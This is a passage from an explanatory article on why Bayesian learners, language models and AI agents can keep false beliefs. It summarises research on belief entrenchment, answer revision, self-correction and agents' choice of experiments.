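where A is the number of observations so far plus a constant for the prior. The learner finds the true slope only if V grows without limit, so the squared gaps must have an infinite sum.

They don't, because a small gap produces little information about the slope. The slope estimate then barely moves, and neither does the next x. When the learner is close to certain, the gap changes by approximately

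D_new ≈ (1 + c × noise / V) × D,

where c measures how strongly x responds to the slope estimate. The multiplier averages 1, but repeated multiplication by such a number usually shrinks the result. If a gap grows by half in one period and shrinks by half in another, it ends at 75% of its original size. As V grows, this shrinkage weakens, which might seem to let the learner off. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps still shrink fast enough for V to stop at a finite value.

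The proof requires the learner's rule to be smooth, so that when the learner is nearly certain, small changes in its belief produce small changes in x. The rule must also satisfy transversality, which requires the learner to change x if it revises its slope and intercept together in a way that leaves its prediction at the current x the same. Data at the current x can't distinguish the revised belief from the old one. The advertising firm's rule satisfies transversality because its choice of x depends only on the slope.

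Under these conditions, the learner has zero probability of learning the slope completely. For almost every true pair of α and β, its estimate settles on a wrong value with probability 1. A learner that knows its own rule can work out in advance that it is certain to fail, which makes it an exception to Belot's complaint that Bayesian learners must be certain of converging to the truth.

Even when it fails this way, the learner never becomes certain of a false value for the slope, because its final belief about the slope keeps a positive variance. The problem is worse for learners that start out nearly sure of a belief close to one of the wrong equilibria. With a suitable prior of this kind, the probability that the learner stays near the wrong belief forever can be as close to 1 as one likes, even though the prior excludes nothing.

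Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertising firms for 5,000 periods. All started with the same prior, whose means equaled the true values, and differed only in the random noise they encountered. By the end, their slope estimates had almost stopped changing. Firms overestimated their baseline sales and underestimated the return on advertising in 56% of cases, and did the reverse in the other 44%.

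Some rules avoid protecting a false belief because they violate transversality. One example is a controller that always chooses x to make its predicted outcome equal a fixed target, as a heating system might aim for 20 degrees. If its slope estimate changes but its prediction at the current x doesn't, the prediction still matches the target, so x doesn't change. But noise also shifts the prediction, and the controller responds with small corrections to x. These corrections shrink so slowly that the sum of their squares is infinite, so they keep providing information about the slope. Kaji and colleagues prove that when the target and true intercept are 0 and the true slope is 1, a controller whose prior is concentrated near the truth learns the slope completely with probability close to 1.

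### Why an optimal learner may stop short

The advertising firm above considers only its current profit. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), by the same three economists, studies a firm that also values future profit and therefore explores. As long as the firm discounts later profits at all, however slightly, its optimal plan still leads to a wrong slope with probability 1.

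This happens because information becomes less valuable as the firm becomes more certain. If the firm's slope estimate is wrong by e, its advertising is also wrong by e, which costs e²/2 per period. An error of 2 costs 2 per period, but an error of 0.1 costs only 0.005. At some point, removing the remaining error would cost the firm more than leaving it.

Kaji and colleagues computed approximately optimal plans for a firm whose true baseline and slope are both 1, and simulated each for 1,000 periods. Firms that started with a prior concentrated around a slope of 0.5 ended with a median estimate of 0.53, and those that started around 1.5 ended at 1.36. These firms were very impatient, valuing each period's profit at only 60% of the previous period's. More patient firms would explore more, but the theorem implies they would still stop before learning the true slope.

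Fudenberg and He's positive result concerns payoffs, so it doesn't contradict this one. A patient learner may lose almost nothing and still hold a false belief about actions it has little reason to take. That belief could cause larger losses if the learner's goal changed, for instance if the advertising firm had to predict the effect of doubling its budget.

### Ways out and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the worse-looking option at random now and then. In the two-option example, a learner that does this in 5% of rounds needs 250 rounds on average to complete 12.5 trials of B. It also keeps choosing A in 5% of rounds after it has learned that B is better, which lowers its average reward by 0.01 per round indefinitely.

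The learner can reduce this loss by exploring less over time, but it must not cut back too fast. If it explores with probability 1/t in round t, the expected number of exploratory trials grows without limit, though it takes about 150,000 rounds to reach 12.5. If the probability is 1/t², the expected number over all rounds is only about 1.64, the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ….

Random trials make no use of what the learner knows. A standard algorithm called UCB1 instead adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and takes the option with the highest total. The bonus is √(η/n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the option and η sets the degree of optimism, so the least-tried options get the largest bonuses. Banihashem and colleagues showed that any fixed η leaves some chance of permanent failure, though this chance can fall exponentially as η rises. To avoid the problem, η has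 to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In their review setting, a small share of optimistic customers does much of the exploring for everyone else, who can read their reviews.

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the learner's current posterior and acts as if it were true. With the Beta(3,7) prior, the learner tries B in about 9% of rounds at first, and more often as B yields rewards. It explores less as it becomes more certain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that the value Thompson sampling achieves converges to that of the best policy in a very broad setting, where the true environment belongs to a known, countable class.

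Thompson sampling also helps with the dogmatic prior. About 1% of its draws don't include the threat of hell, and this share doesn't shrink while the agent keeps to its habit, so the agent will eventually act on one of them. Thompson sampling usually doesn't help the learner in Fudenberg and He's example. The chance of a draw that favours B starts at 5% and falls so quickly with each payment of 1/2 that the learner has about a 90% chance of never trying B. Leike's guarantee doesn't apply to this learner because its prior gives zero probability to the exact truth.

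Exploration is also dangerous when mistakes are permanent. For example, an agent that runs a command to see whether it deletes a database may lose the data. Leike notes that exploration can lead an agent into a trap it can't escape, and his result on Thompson sampling's regret assumes an environment that lets the agent recover.

Variation can also come from outside the learner. A recommendation system serves users with different needs, so the option that looks best changes from user to user, and the system gathers varied data without deliberate exploration. Slivkins and colleagues found that enough of this variety lets a greedy learner succeed when payoffs are linear in the relevant features. If the learner can assume only that similar situations have similar payoffs, greedy learning fails in almost all cases, even with this variety.

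A manager can also create variation on purpose by ordering the advertising firm to raise or lower its chosen x by 0.5, at random, in each period. After 400 periods, the standard error of the slope estimate would be about 0.1, at a cost of 0.125 per period. A firm that believed the slope was 8 when it was really 10 would soon recover this cost, since its mistake loses 2 per period. After that, the remaining uncertainty would cost only about 0.005 per period, so a firm that cares only about profit would cancel the order. Learning the slope exactly would require keeping the order in force at a loss.

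## Revising an answer during a conversation or task

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the whole context through its weights and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so only new text in the context can make a different answer more likely.

A correction competes with what training stored in the model's weights, which works like a prior. It also competes with the model's own earlier answer, which stays in the context and can keep influencing what the model writes.

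In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how much models learn from new text. In each of five rounds, a model had to recommend one of three flights to a simulated user. After each round it saw which flight the user preferred, so it could work out how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A program that applied Bayes' rule to all 624 possible users predicted 58% of choices correctly after one round and 81% after five. GPT-4.1 Mini improved only from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. People who took the assistant's place improved from 39% to 47%.

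When real people replaced the simulated users, several small models did well after one round but then failed to improve. Qiu and colleagues think the models were relying on prior knowledge about travellers, such as that most prefer cheap flights. A model like this will keep making mistakes about a traveller with unusual tastes, however many of that traveller's choices it is given.

### The Martingale Score

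A rational learner's belief is a martingale under its own probabilities, so its current belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next update. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They recorded how strongly a model favoured each of many claims before and after some reasoning, and fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error.

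The slope M is the Martingale Score. With b for the prior belief in each claim, Δ for the change, and bars for averages over all the claims, the formula is

M = Σ (Δ − Δ̄)(b − b̄) / Σ (b − b̄)².

A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident in claims it already favoured and less confident in those it doubted, a pattern He et al. call belief entrenchment.

Suppose a model assigns three claims probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, then revises them to 14%, 50% and 86% after reasoning. The changes are −0.06, 0 and +0.06. The numerator is 0.036 and the denominator is 0.18, so M is 0.2. If the first claim had risen to 26% instead, M would be zero, because the least likely claim would have gained as much as the most likely one.

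He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting events, judging contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept research papers. Another model read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt had positive scores. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. With no special prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.002 on forecasts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.076. Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it.

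A model can also get a positive score just because it is too cautious at first. If claims it rates at 80% turn out true 90% of the time, good evidence will raise its belief in those claims on average. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because combinations with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. He and colleagues couldn't show the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of a paper's quality. They studied how models respond to their own reasoning and left the search for new outside evidence to later work.

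### Changing one belief without damaging others

A good correction changes the beliefs it is relevant to and leaves the others unchanged. *AGM-Bench* tests whether language models do this, using a theory named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The theory treats beliefs as a set of statements without probabilities, and its postulates restrict how the set may change in response to new information.

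Suppose an assistant believes that a meeting is on Tuesday in room 4 and that Ana will attend. A user then says that the meeting is on Thursday. Four of the postulates have these consequences:

- Success requires the assistant to believe that the meeting is on Thursday.
- Consistency forbids it from also believing that the meeting is on Tuesday.
- Preservation requires it to keep unrelated beliefs, such as the room number.
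- Inclusion forbids it from adding beliefs that don't follow from what it knew and what the user said, such as that Ana can no longer come.

The benchmark tested seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Preservation and Inclusion. Over several revisions, models kept information that a later message had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions.

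These postulates describe rational revision, but a rational revision can still lead away from the truth. For example, a model that believed every falsehood a user told it would satisfy the Success postulate.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test in which a program can calculate the correct beliefs after every message. One of its two tasks gives the model a list of possible rules, such as "the numbers add up to more than 10". The model sees sets of three numbers, each marked as fitting or breaking a hidden rule, and must list every rule that is still possible. In the other task, the model uses instrument readings to narrow down the faults in an electric circuit.

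Some messages in BeliefTrack add no new information, so the model's list of possibilities should not change. Others correct earlier evidence, so the model must restore possibilities it had ruled out. Others contain irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority. On the rule task, the open model Qwen3.5-9B failed 47% of cases with no new information, 60% of those with a correction and 84% of those with irrelevant pressure. These figures are high partly because Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. In a smaller trial with irrelevant text, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 20 to 47% of cases.

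The further back the faulty evidence was in the conversation, the more often models failed to undo its effects. When Xu and colleagues asked models to rank all the possible rules, those that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom.

### Second thoughts without new evidence

The easiest way to look for a mistake is to ask the model to check its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023, published at a conference in 2024) substantially weakened the early evidence that this works. It found that without outside feedback, models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks and sometimes did worse. Some of the earlier gains came from using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

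Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models and separated the good that revision does from the harm. The change in accuracy is

(1 − A) × R − A × H,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils.

When revising its answers to a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 43% because most of its first answers were wrong. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would fall to about 72%, and revision would help only models that started below about 65%. The 17% is suspiciously low, since this model normally solves most such problems when it reasons step by step. Much of the gain may therefore come from a poor first attempt.

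Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on maths problems, and for 9 of 26 on problems about cause and effect. In a separate comparison on the yes-or-no questions, all five instructions tested lowered average accuracy. Instructions that pushed models harder to switch answers added more harm than good.

Zhang also trained small programs to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. On the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 72%, but revising selectively raised it to 86%. On the cause-and-effect problems, the program for one coding model blocked the useful revisions, so accuracy stayed at 56%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 84%.

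The results are better when a model can check its answer against something explicit. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models logic puzzles that required making a long formula true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. A second attempt raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

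On a set of hard multiple-choice problems, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues had other models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each part of a large reasoning test, and found that revision tended to help more where verification was easier (rank correlation 0.65). In those tasks, the model can use the question to check its answer on its own, but it has no comparable way to check a date it has misremembered.

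### Signs of error inside the model

Some models can detect some of their own errors, even on factual questions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had approved.

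The model's stated confidence predicted which errors it would flag, but its internal activity was a better predictor. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity just after the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.89 at distinguishing errors the model would flag from those it would miss, while stated confidence scored 0.74.

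Detecting that an answer is wrong isn't enough to correct it. When the model changed a wrong answer, its stated confidence and other outward signs couldn't predict whether the new answer would be right. The probe could, but only weakly, with a score of 0.61. A system could perhaps use such probes to decide when to retry and when to look for outside help, but with a score of 0.61, many of those decisions would be wrong.

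### What one bit from outside adds

An outside signal can help even if it indicates only that the answer is wrong. If the signal is reliable, the model keeps every right answer, so H in Zhang's formula falls to zero.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested how well models correct an answer when told only whether it is right, in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They had eight open models write their reasoning as separate steps. When an outside check rejected the final answer, the model looked for its first faulty step, discarded everything from that step on, and continued from there. Samanta and colleagues report a "self-correction lift" of 15 to 31% from this method.

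Part of any such gain comes from trying again. On a question with four options, a model that knows its first choice is wrong will be right a third of the time if it picks at random from the rest. To measure what the separate steps contributed, Samanta and colleagues ran the same procedure on the same reasoning joined into one continuous text. The version with separate steps corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions. When models had to judge their own answers without the outside check, the method matched or beat other unaided methods, but its success depended on how well each model could recognise a wrong answer.

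### When someone else seems to have made the mistake

A model may fail to point out an error partly because the error appears in its own reasoning. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by keeping the text of a false claim identical and changing only its apparent source. In one maths problem, they planted the claim that 5 × 16 = 96 in the model's reasoning and told the model to check its work and name any mistake. In other versions, they also repeated the claim as a user message, a calculator result or a note in the system's memory.

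Llama 3.3 70B never named the maths error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It named the error in 60% of cases when the incorrect claim also came from the user and 87% when it came from memory, but only 3% when it came from the calculator. GPT-4o named the error in 40% of cases when it appeared only in its own reasoning and 90% when the claim came from the user. At least one outside source produced a statistically significant improvement in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each tested on 30 problems.

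Repetition alone didn't explain the effect, since repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5 72B's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues gave the same model a general warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it named the mistake in 3% of cases, compared with 17% after the standard instruction and 70% when the claim came from memory.

However, changing the source affected the accuracy of final answers by only a small, statistically insignificant amount, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the earlier error. The experiment therefore shows how to make a model point out its mistake, which would help a person or another program that reads the reasoning. The method also requires someone to find the false claim first.

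Models were also reluctant to adopt false claims from outside. On maths problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5 72B adopted false claims from its own reasoning 83% of the time, but from outside sources at most 3% of the time. Adding a one-sentence instruction to treat its memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. A wrong note in a memory file could therefore do much more damage if the system's instructions tell the model to trust its notes.

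### Why models rarely take back a wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when its weights contain a fact that refutes it. For example, a model may name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, yet correctly answer "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected many wrong answers that three small models contradicted when questioned separately. They then let each model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would take the answer back. The models did so in 1.5 to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

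Yang and Jia trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated quiz questions and used its output to measure what the model believed at that moment. The probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in the new cases but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. Models seem to have kept wrong answers because they treated them as true while writing.

Yang and Jia changed this internal state directly to test whether it caused the behaviour. They averaged the model's internal activity after correct quiz answers, did the same for incorrect ones, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference at the last token of a new answer to push the model towards disbelief, the model took back more than 70% of its answers. Adding the difference brought the rate close to zero.

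Pushing the models towards disbelief gave them a chance to notice the conflict, because they kept writing after they answered. Without this push, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer 74% of the time on questions like the one about politicians. With it, the model almost always continued, often adding details such as a birthplace. But the push also made the model doubt correct answers, and in one version of the test, only half of the answers it took back were wrong.

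Training worked more selectively. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on examples that confirmed right answers and rejected wrong ones. On new politician questions, the model retracted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 26%, although the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. After training, the original probe also distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, which suggests that training had improved the model's internal judgement as well as its wording. Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, which often stop to correct a mistake.

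### Training a model to update

Training can also teach a model to learn more from each new piece of evidence. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on records of the flight task. In one version, the assistant in the records always recommended the flight the user preferred. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, the assistant was the program that followed Bayes' rule, so it often guessed wrong in early rounds.

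The imperfect teacher worked better, probably because its guesses depended only on what the user had already chosen, so the models could learn how to get from those choices to the guess. By contrast, nobody could work out the correct early answers from the evidence available at that point. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's accuracy after the last round, including on two tasks it was not trained on.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Bayesian teaching |
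|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The shopping task used descriptions of real products, and the range of possible preferences was too wide for an exact Bayesian program to handle. The models therefore applied some of their skill in updating to a problem that their Bayesian teacher couldn't have solved, though training directly on shopping still worked better. With human users, the models improved from round to round after Bayesian teaching, but they stayed well below their accuracy with simulated users because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

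Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied the trained Gemma model. It agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers, and its mistakes were more often the program's second choice. Probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle of the network. When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied these estimates into the version trained on correct answers, its choices moved part of the way towards the program's. However, more accurate estimates didn't reliably come with better recommendations, so there is only partial evidence that the model uses the estimates to make its recommendations.

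Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on BeliefTrack. The reward was the number of possibilities that the model's list shared with the correct list, divided by the number that appeared in either. A model that listed B and C when the correct list was A and B would receive 1/3. After training on the rule task alone, Qwen3.5-9B failed 8% of the rule cases that included a correction, down from 60%. Its failure rate on the circuit task, which was not part of its training, fell from 63% to 21%. Written instructions on how to track beliefs had not consistently helped.

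Although the training contained no irrelevant pressure, failures under such pressure fell from 84% to 19% on the rule task and from 95% to 35% on the circuit task. Both tasks are artificial, with exact definitions of what counts as evidence. Real users mix corrections with opinions, preferences and emotion, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much might ignore a correction it should accept.

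## How AI agents use evidence from their own experiments

In a conversation, an AI system gets most of its evidence from the user. An agent that can run code, change settings or operate instruments can also gather evidence itself, so it could correct a false belief before anyone else notices the error. To do so, it has to form rival hypotheses, choose an experiment, work out what each hypothesis predicts, observe the result and revise its belief.

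Suppose a web page loads slowly and a coding agent blames the database, but the page's very large images could also be the cause. Loading the page without the images is a discriminating experiment, meaning that its result depends on which hypothesis is true. Reloading the page unchanged would not help, because both hypotheses predict another slow load. If the page loads fast without the images, the agent should drop its database hypothesis. But it may never think of the images, never load the page without them, or keep tuning the database even after seeing the page load fast.

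### Choosing tests that could prove a guess wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was "any three increasing numbers", and six people got it right at their first announcement. Those who got it wrong had mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess at the rule.

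Someone who guesses "each number is 2 more than the last" might test 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes under both the guess and the true rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test can't distinguish them. Testing 1, 2, 3 would distinguish them, because the answer is no under the guess but yes under the true rule.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) turned this task into a game for eleven language models, counting three Qwen models twice because they can answer with or without reasoning first. Each game began with a set of three numbers that fitted four different rules, including the hidden one. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a new set and learned whether that set fitted the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues measured bias as the number of proposed sets that broke the model's own guess divided by the number that fitted it. The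 ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly proposed sets that fitted its guess. Depending on the model, they found the hidden rule in 6 to 73% of 80 games.

Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but factors other than this bias also matter. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

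Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people helped some of the models. The first was to propose a new set that is the opposite of the last in some respect. The second was to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. Across the six models that reasoned first, the two instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, since Qwen3-8B wrote much more per turn under both instructions. But QwQ-32B wrote less under the first instruction and still improved from 50% to 59%.

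Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the tests it had proposed under the first instruction. After training, it found more rules without the instruction and was better at working out which objects switch on a machine. It also recovered more often from wrong answers to competition maths problems. With up to five retries after being told its answer was wrong, it solved 60% of one set, up from 33% before training. The gains for a 32-billion-weight model were too small to be statistically significant.

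Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits the current guess can still be useful, because it can refute a guess that is too broad. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were generally broad. In other problems, the better measure is whether rival guesses predict different results for the test.

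Good experiments also isolate causes. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven older models could discover a hidden equation, such as A + B/C, by setting the variables and watching the output. Without guidance or examples, the models analysed in detail changed one variable at a time in only 22% of their experiments. When instructed to do so, they did it in 92%.

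The guidance raised Llama 3.3 70B's success from 13% to 25%. The guided version also checked the model's hypotheses against the true equation, but adding that check alone left success at 13%. In another version, the researchers collected the data in advance, with one variable changing at a time. Even with this data, no model found more than 17% of the equations without worked examples, so models can have good evidence and still fail to use it.

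### Repairing a system without finding the fault

To find out where agents fail to use the evidence, researchers need to know what each experiment could have revealed. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues built simulated organisms for this purpose in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026). Each has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. The names are invented, so agents can't rely on remembered biology. A hidden fault holds one gene at high or low activity, or keeps one signal permanently on.

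Gogleva and colleagues ran 420 sessions, giving 60 faulty organisms to each of seven models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5. In each session, the agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals and observe the organism's traits. It must then name the fault before it can try a repair, and it cannot change its answer.

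Agents were better at repairing organisms than at diagnosing their faults. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but scored only 55% and 35% on diagnosis, respectively. A repair can work without correcting the fault, because changing a gene further down the chain may cancel the fault's effects. An evaluator who checked only for recovery would therefore miss many false beliefs about the cause.

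Running too few experiments does not seem to explain the agents' wrong diagnoses. Models that ran more experiments generally diagnosed better, but the pattern disappeared within each model. Sessions with more experiments than their model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the other sessions.

A lack of informative experiments doesn't explain most of the agents' failures. Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault under every available experiment. In 14 organisms, only the true fault matched the initial readings. In 39, other faults also matched, but experiments could rule them out. Only seven had another fault that no experiment could distinguish from the true one. The agents diagnosed 31% of faults in the first group and 30% in the second, so having other faults to rule out made little difference.

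The agents chose their experiments poorly. For the 43 organisms with at least one rival that an experiment could rule out, 24.1% of the agents' choices were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of random choices, a difference of about one experiment in 20.

Agents usually came across useful evidence because it was common. Ten experiments chosen at random would include at least one discriminating experiment about 88% of the time. In 91% of sessions with these organisms, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before its diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right answer. The evidence was rarely hard to isolate, since 97% of these sessions included a discriminating result from changing a single gene or signal. After first seeing such a result, agents typically ran another 16 experiments.

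Even a perfect reasoner might not have succeeded every time, because Gogleva and colleagues identified the discriminating experiments using each organism's true wiring, which the agents had to infer from their results. In 15 of the 39 organisms where experiments could rule out every rival, doing so took more than one experiment.

One session shows how an agent can keep a false belief despite evidence against it. The agent suspected a gene called G008 and manipulated it in three ways. Each time, one trait came out closer to the value expected under the true fault than to the value expected under a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, blamed G008 and then made a successful repair. Before that diagnosis, none of its single-gene experiments had separated the two faults by the full margin that Gogleva and colleagues require. The agent ran one that did only after the diagnosis, and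 one trait measured 0.60 instead of the 0.79 expected under its hypothesis.

### Working out what each hypothesis predicts

Gogleva and colleagues then tested the later steps separately. They first gave each model two possible faults, the result each fault would produce in a single experiment, and the actual result. All seven models chose the right fault in at least 97% of cases. When the researchers assigned a working hypothesis and asked whether to keep it, most models still answered almost perfectly. The exception was DeepSeek V3, which abandoned a correct hypothesis about a quarter of the time.

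The models did much worse at recognising uninformative results. When both faults predicted almost the same reading, the models correctly called the result undetermined in only 30 to 53% of answers. They usually picked whichever prediction was closer, even though the difference was smaller than the measurement noise. When given a working hypothesis, they switched to the rival without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 such cases.

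Next, each model read the full record of a real session, which typically contained 22 experiments. In the first version, the record came with two possible faults and the result expected from each fault in every experiment. In the second, the model was given the two faults but had to work out the expected results itself. In the third, it was given only the record and had to name the fault. The table compares the share of correct answers with the share of correct diagnoses each model had made itself for the same 43 organisms.

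| Model | Faults and predictions given | Faults given | Only the record given | Model's own session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

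Models could find the decisive experiment in a long record when they were given each hypothesis's predictions. Without the predictions, several did little better than guessing between the two faults, which would be right about half the time. Withholding the predictions led to the same drop when the models read records from Qwen 3.5's sessions. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with working out what each hypothesis predicts, which requires understanding how the genes affect one another.

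The experiments also matter more than the earlier comparison suggested. All but one of the records in the table came from Opus 4.6. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 9% to 37% when it read these records, so its own investigations had produced worse evidence.

Other explanations are possible. The models had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which is little space for working out the effects of 22 experiments under two hypotheses, so longer reasoning might help. Qwen 3.5 also did better when it had to name the fault without being given options than when it chose between two, which trouble with deriving predictions doesn't explain.

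### Testing the true cause in both directions

Agents that found the fault had usually both raised and lowered the true cause. When they did, they diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when they changed the cause in only one direction and 0% when they never changed it. The pattern held for all seven models. Success rates after testing in both directions ranged from 53% for GPT-5.1 to 84% for Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1.

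Testing a gene in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, because the agent can compare the effects of opposite changes. Geneticists do something similar when they both silence and activate a gene. But an agent may also test a gene in both directions because it already suspects that gene, and an agent that suspects the right gene is more likely to name it in the end.

Some results fit this second explanation. The agent that wrongly blamed G008 had tested it in three ways, so thorough testing didn't prevent the error. DeepSeek V3 tested in both directions at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 but identified 22% of the faults, while Opus identified 53%. Researchers could check whether the method itself helps by requiring some agents, chosen at random, to test every suspect in both directions and comparing their diagnoses with those of the other agents.

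### Ignored evidence in scientific tasks

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in more realistic work. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, on tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and running molecular simulations. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and newer ones, including GPT-5.5, have since appeared.

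To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers sampled traces, which are records of everything an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or final commitments, and marked which steps drew on which others. In a check on 25 traces, its labels matched those of human experts about 96% of the time.

The agents gathered a result and then ignored it in 68% of the traces. They left a hypothesis untested in 53%, and they revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26%. They used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%.

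In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 suspected that a molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum of one. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed a signal from three. The model wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. It then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and gave isopropyl ester as its final answer.

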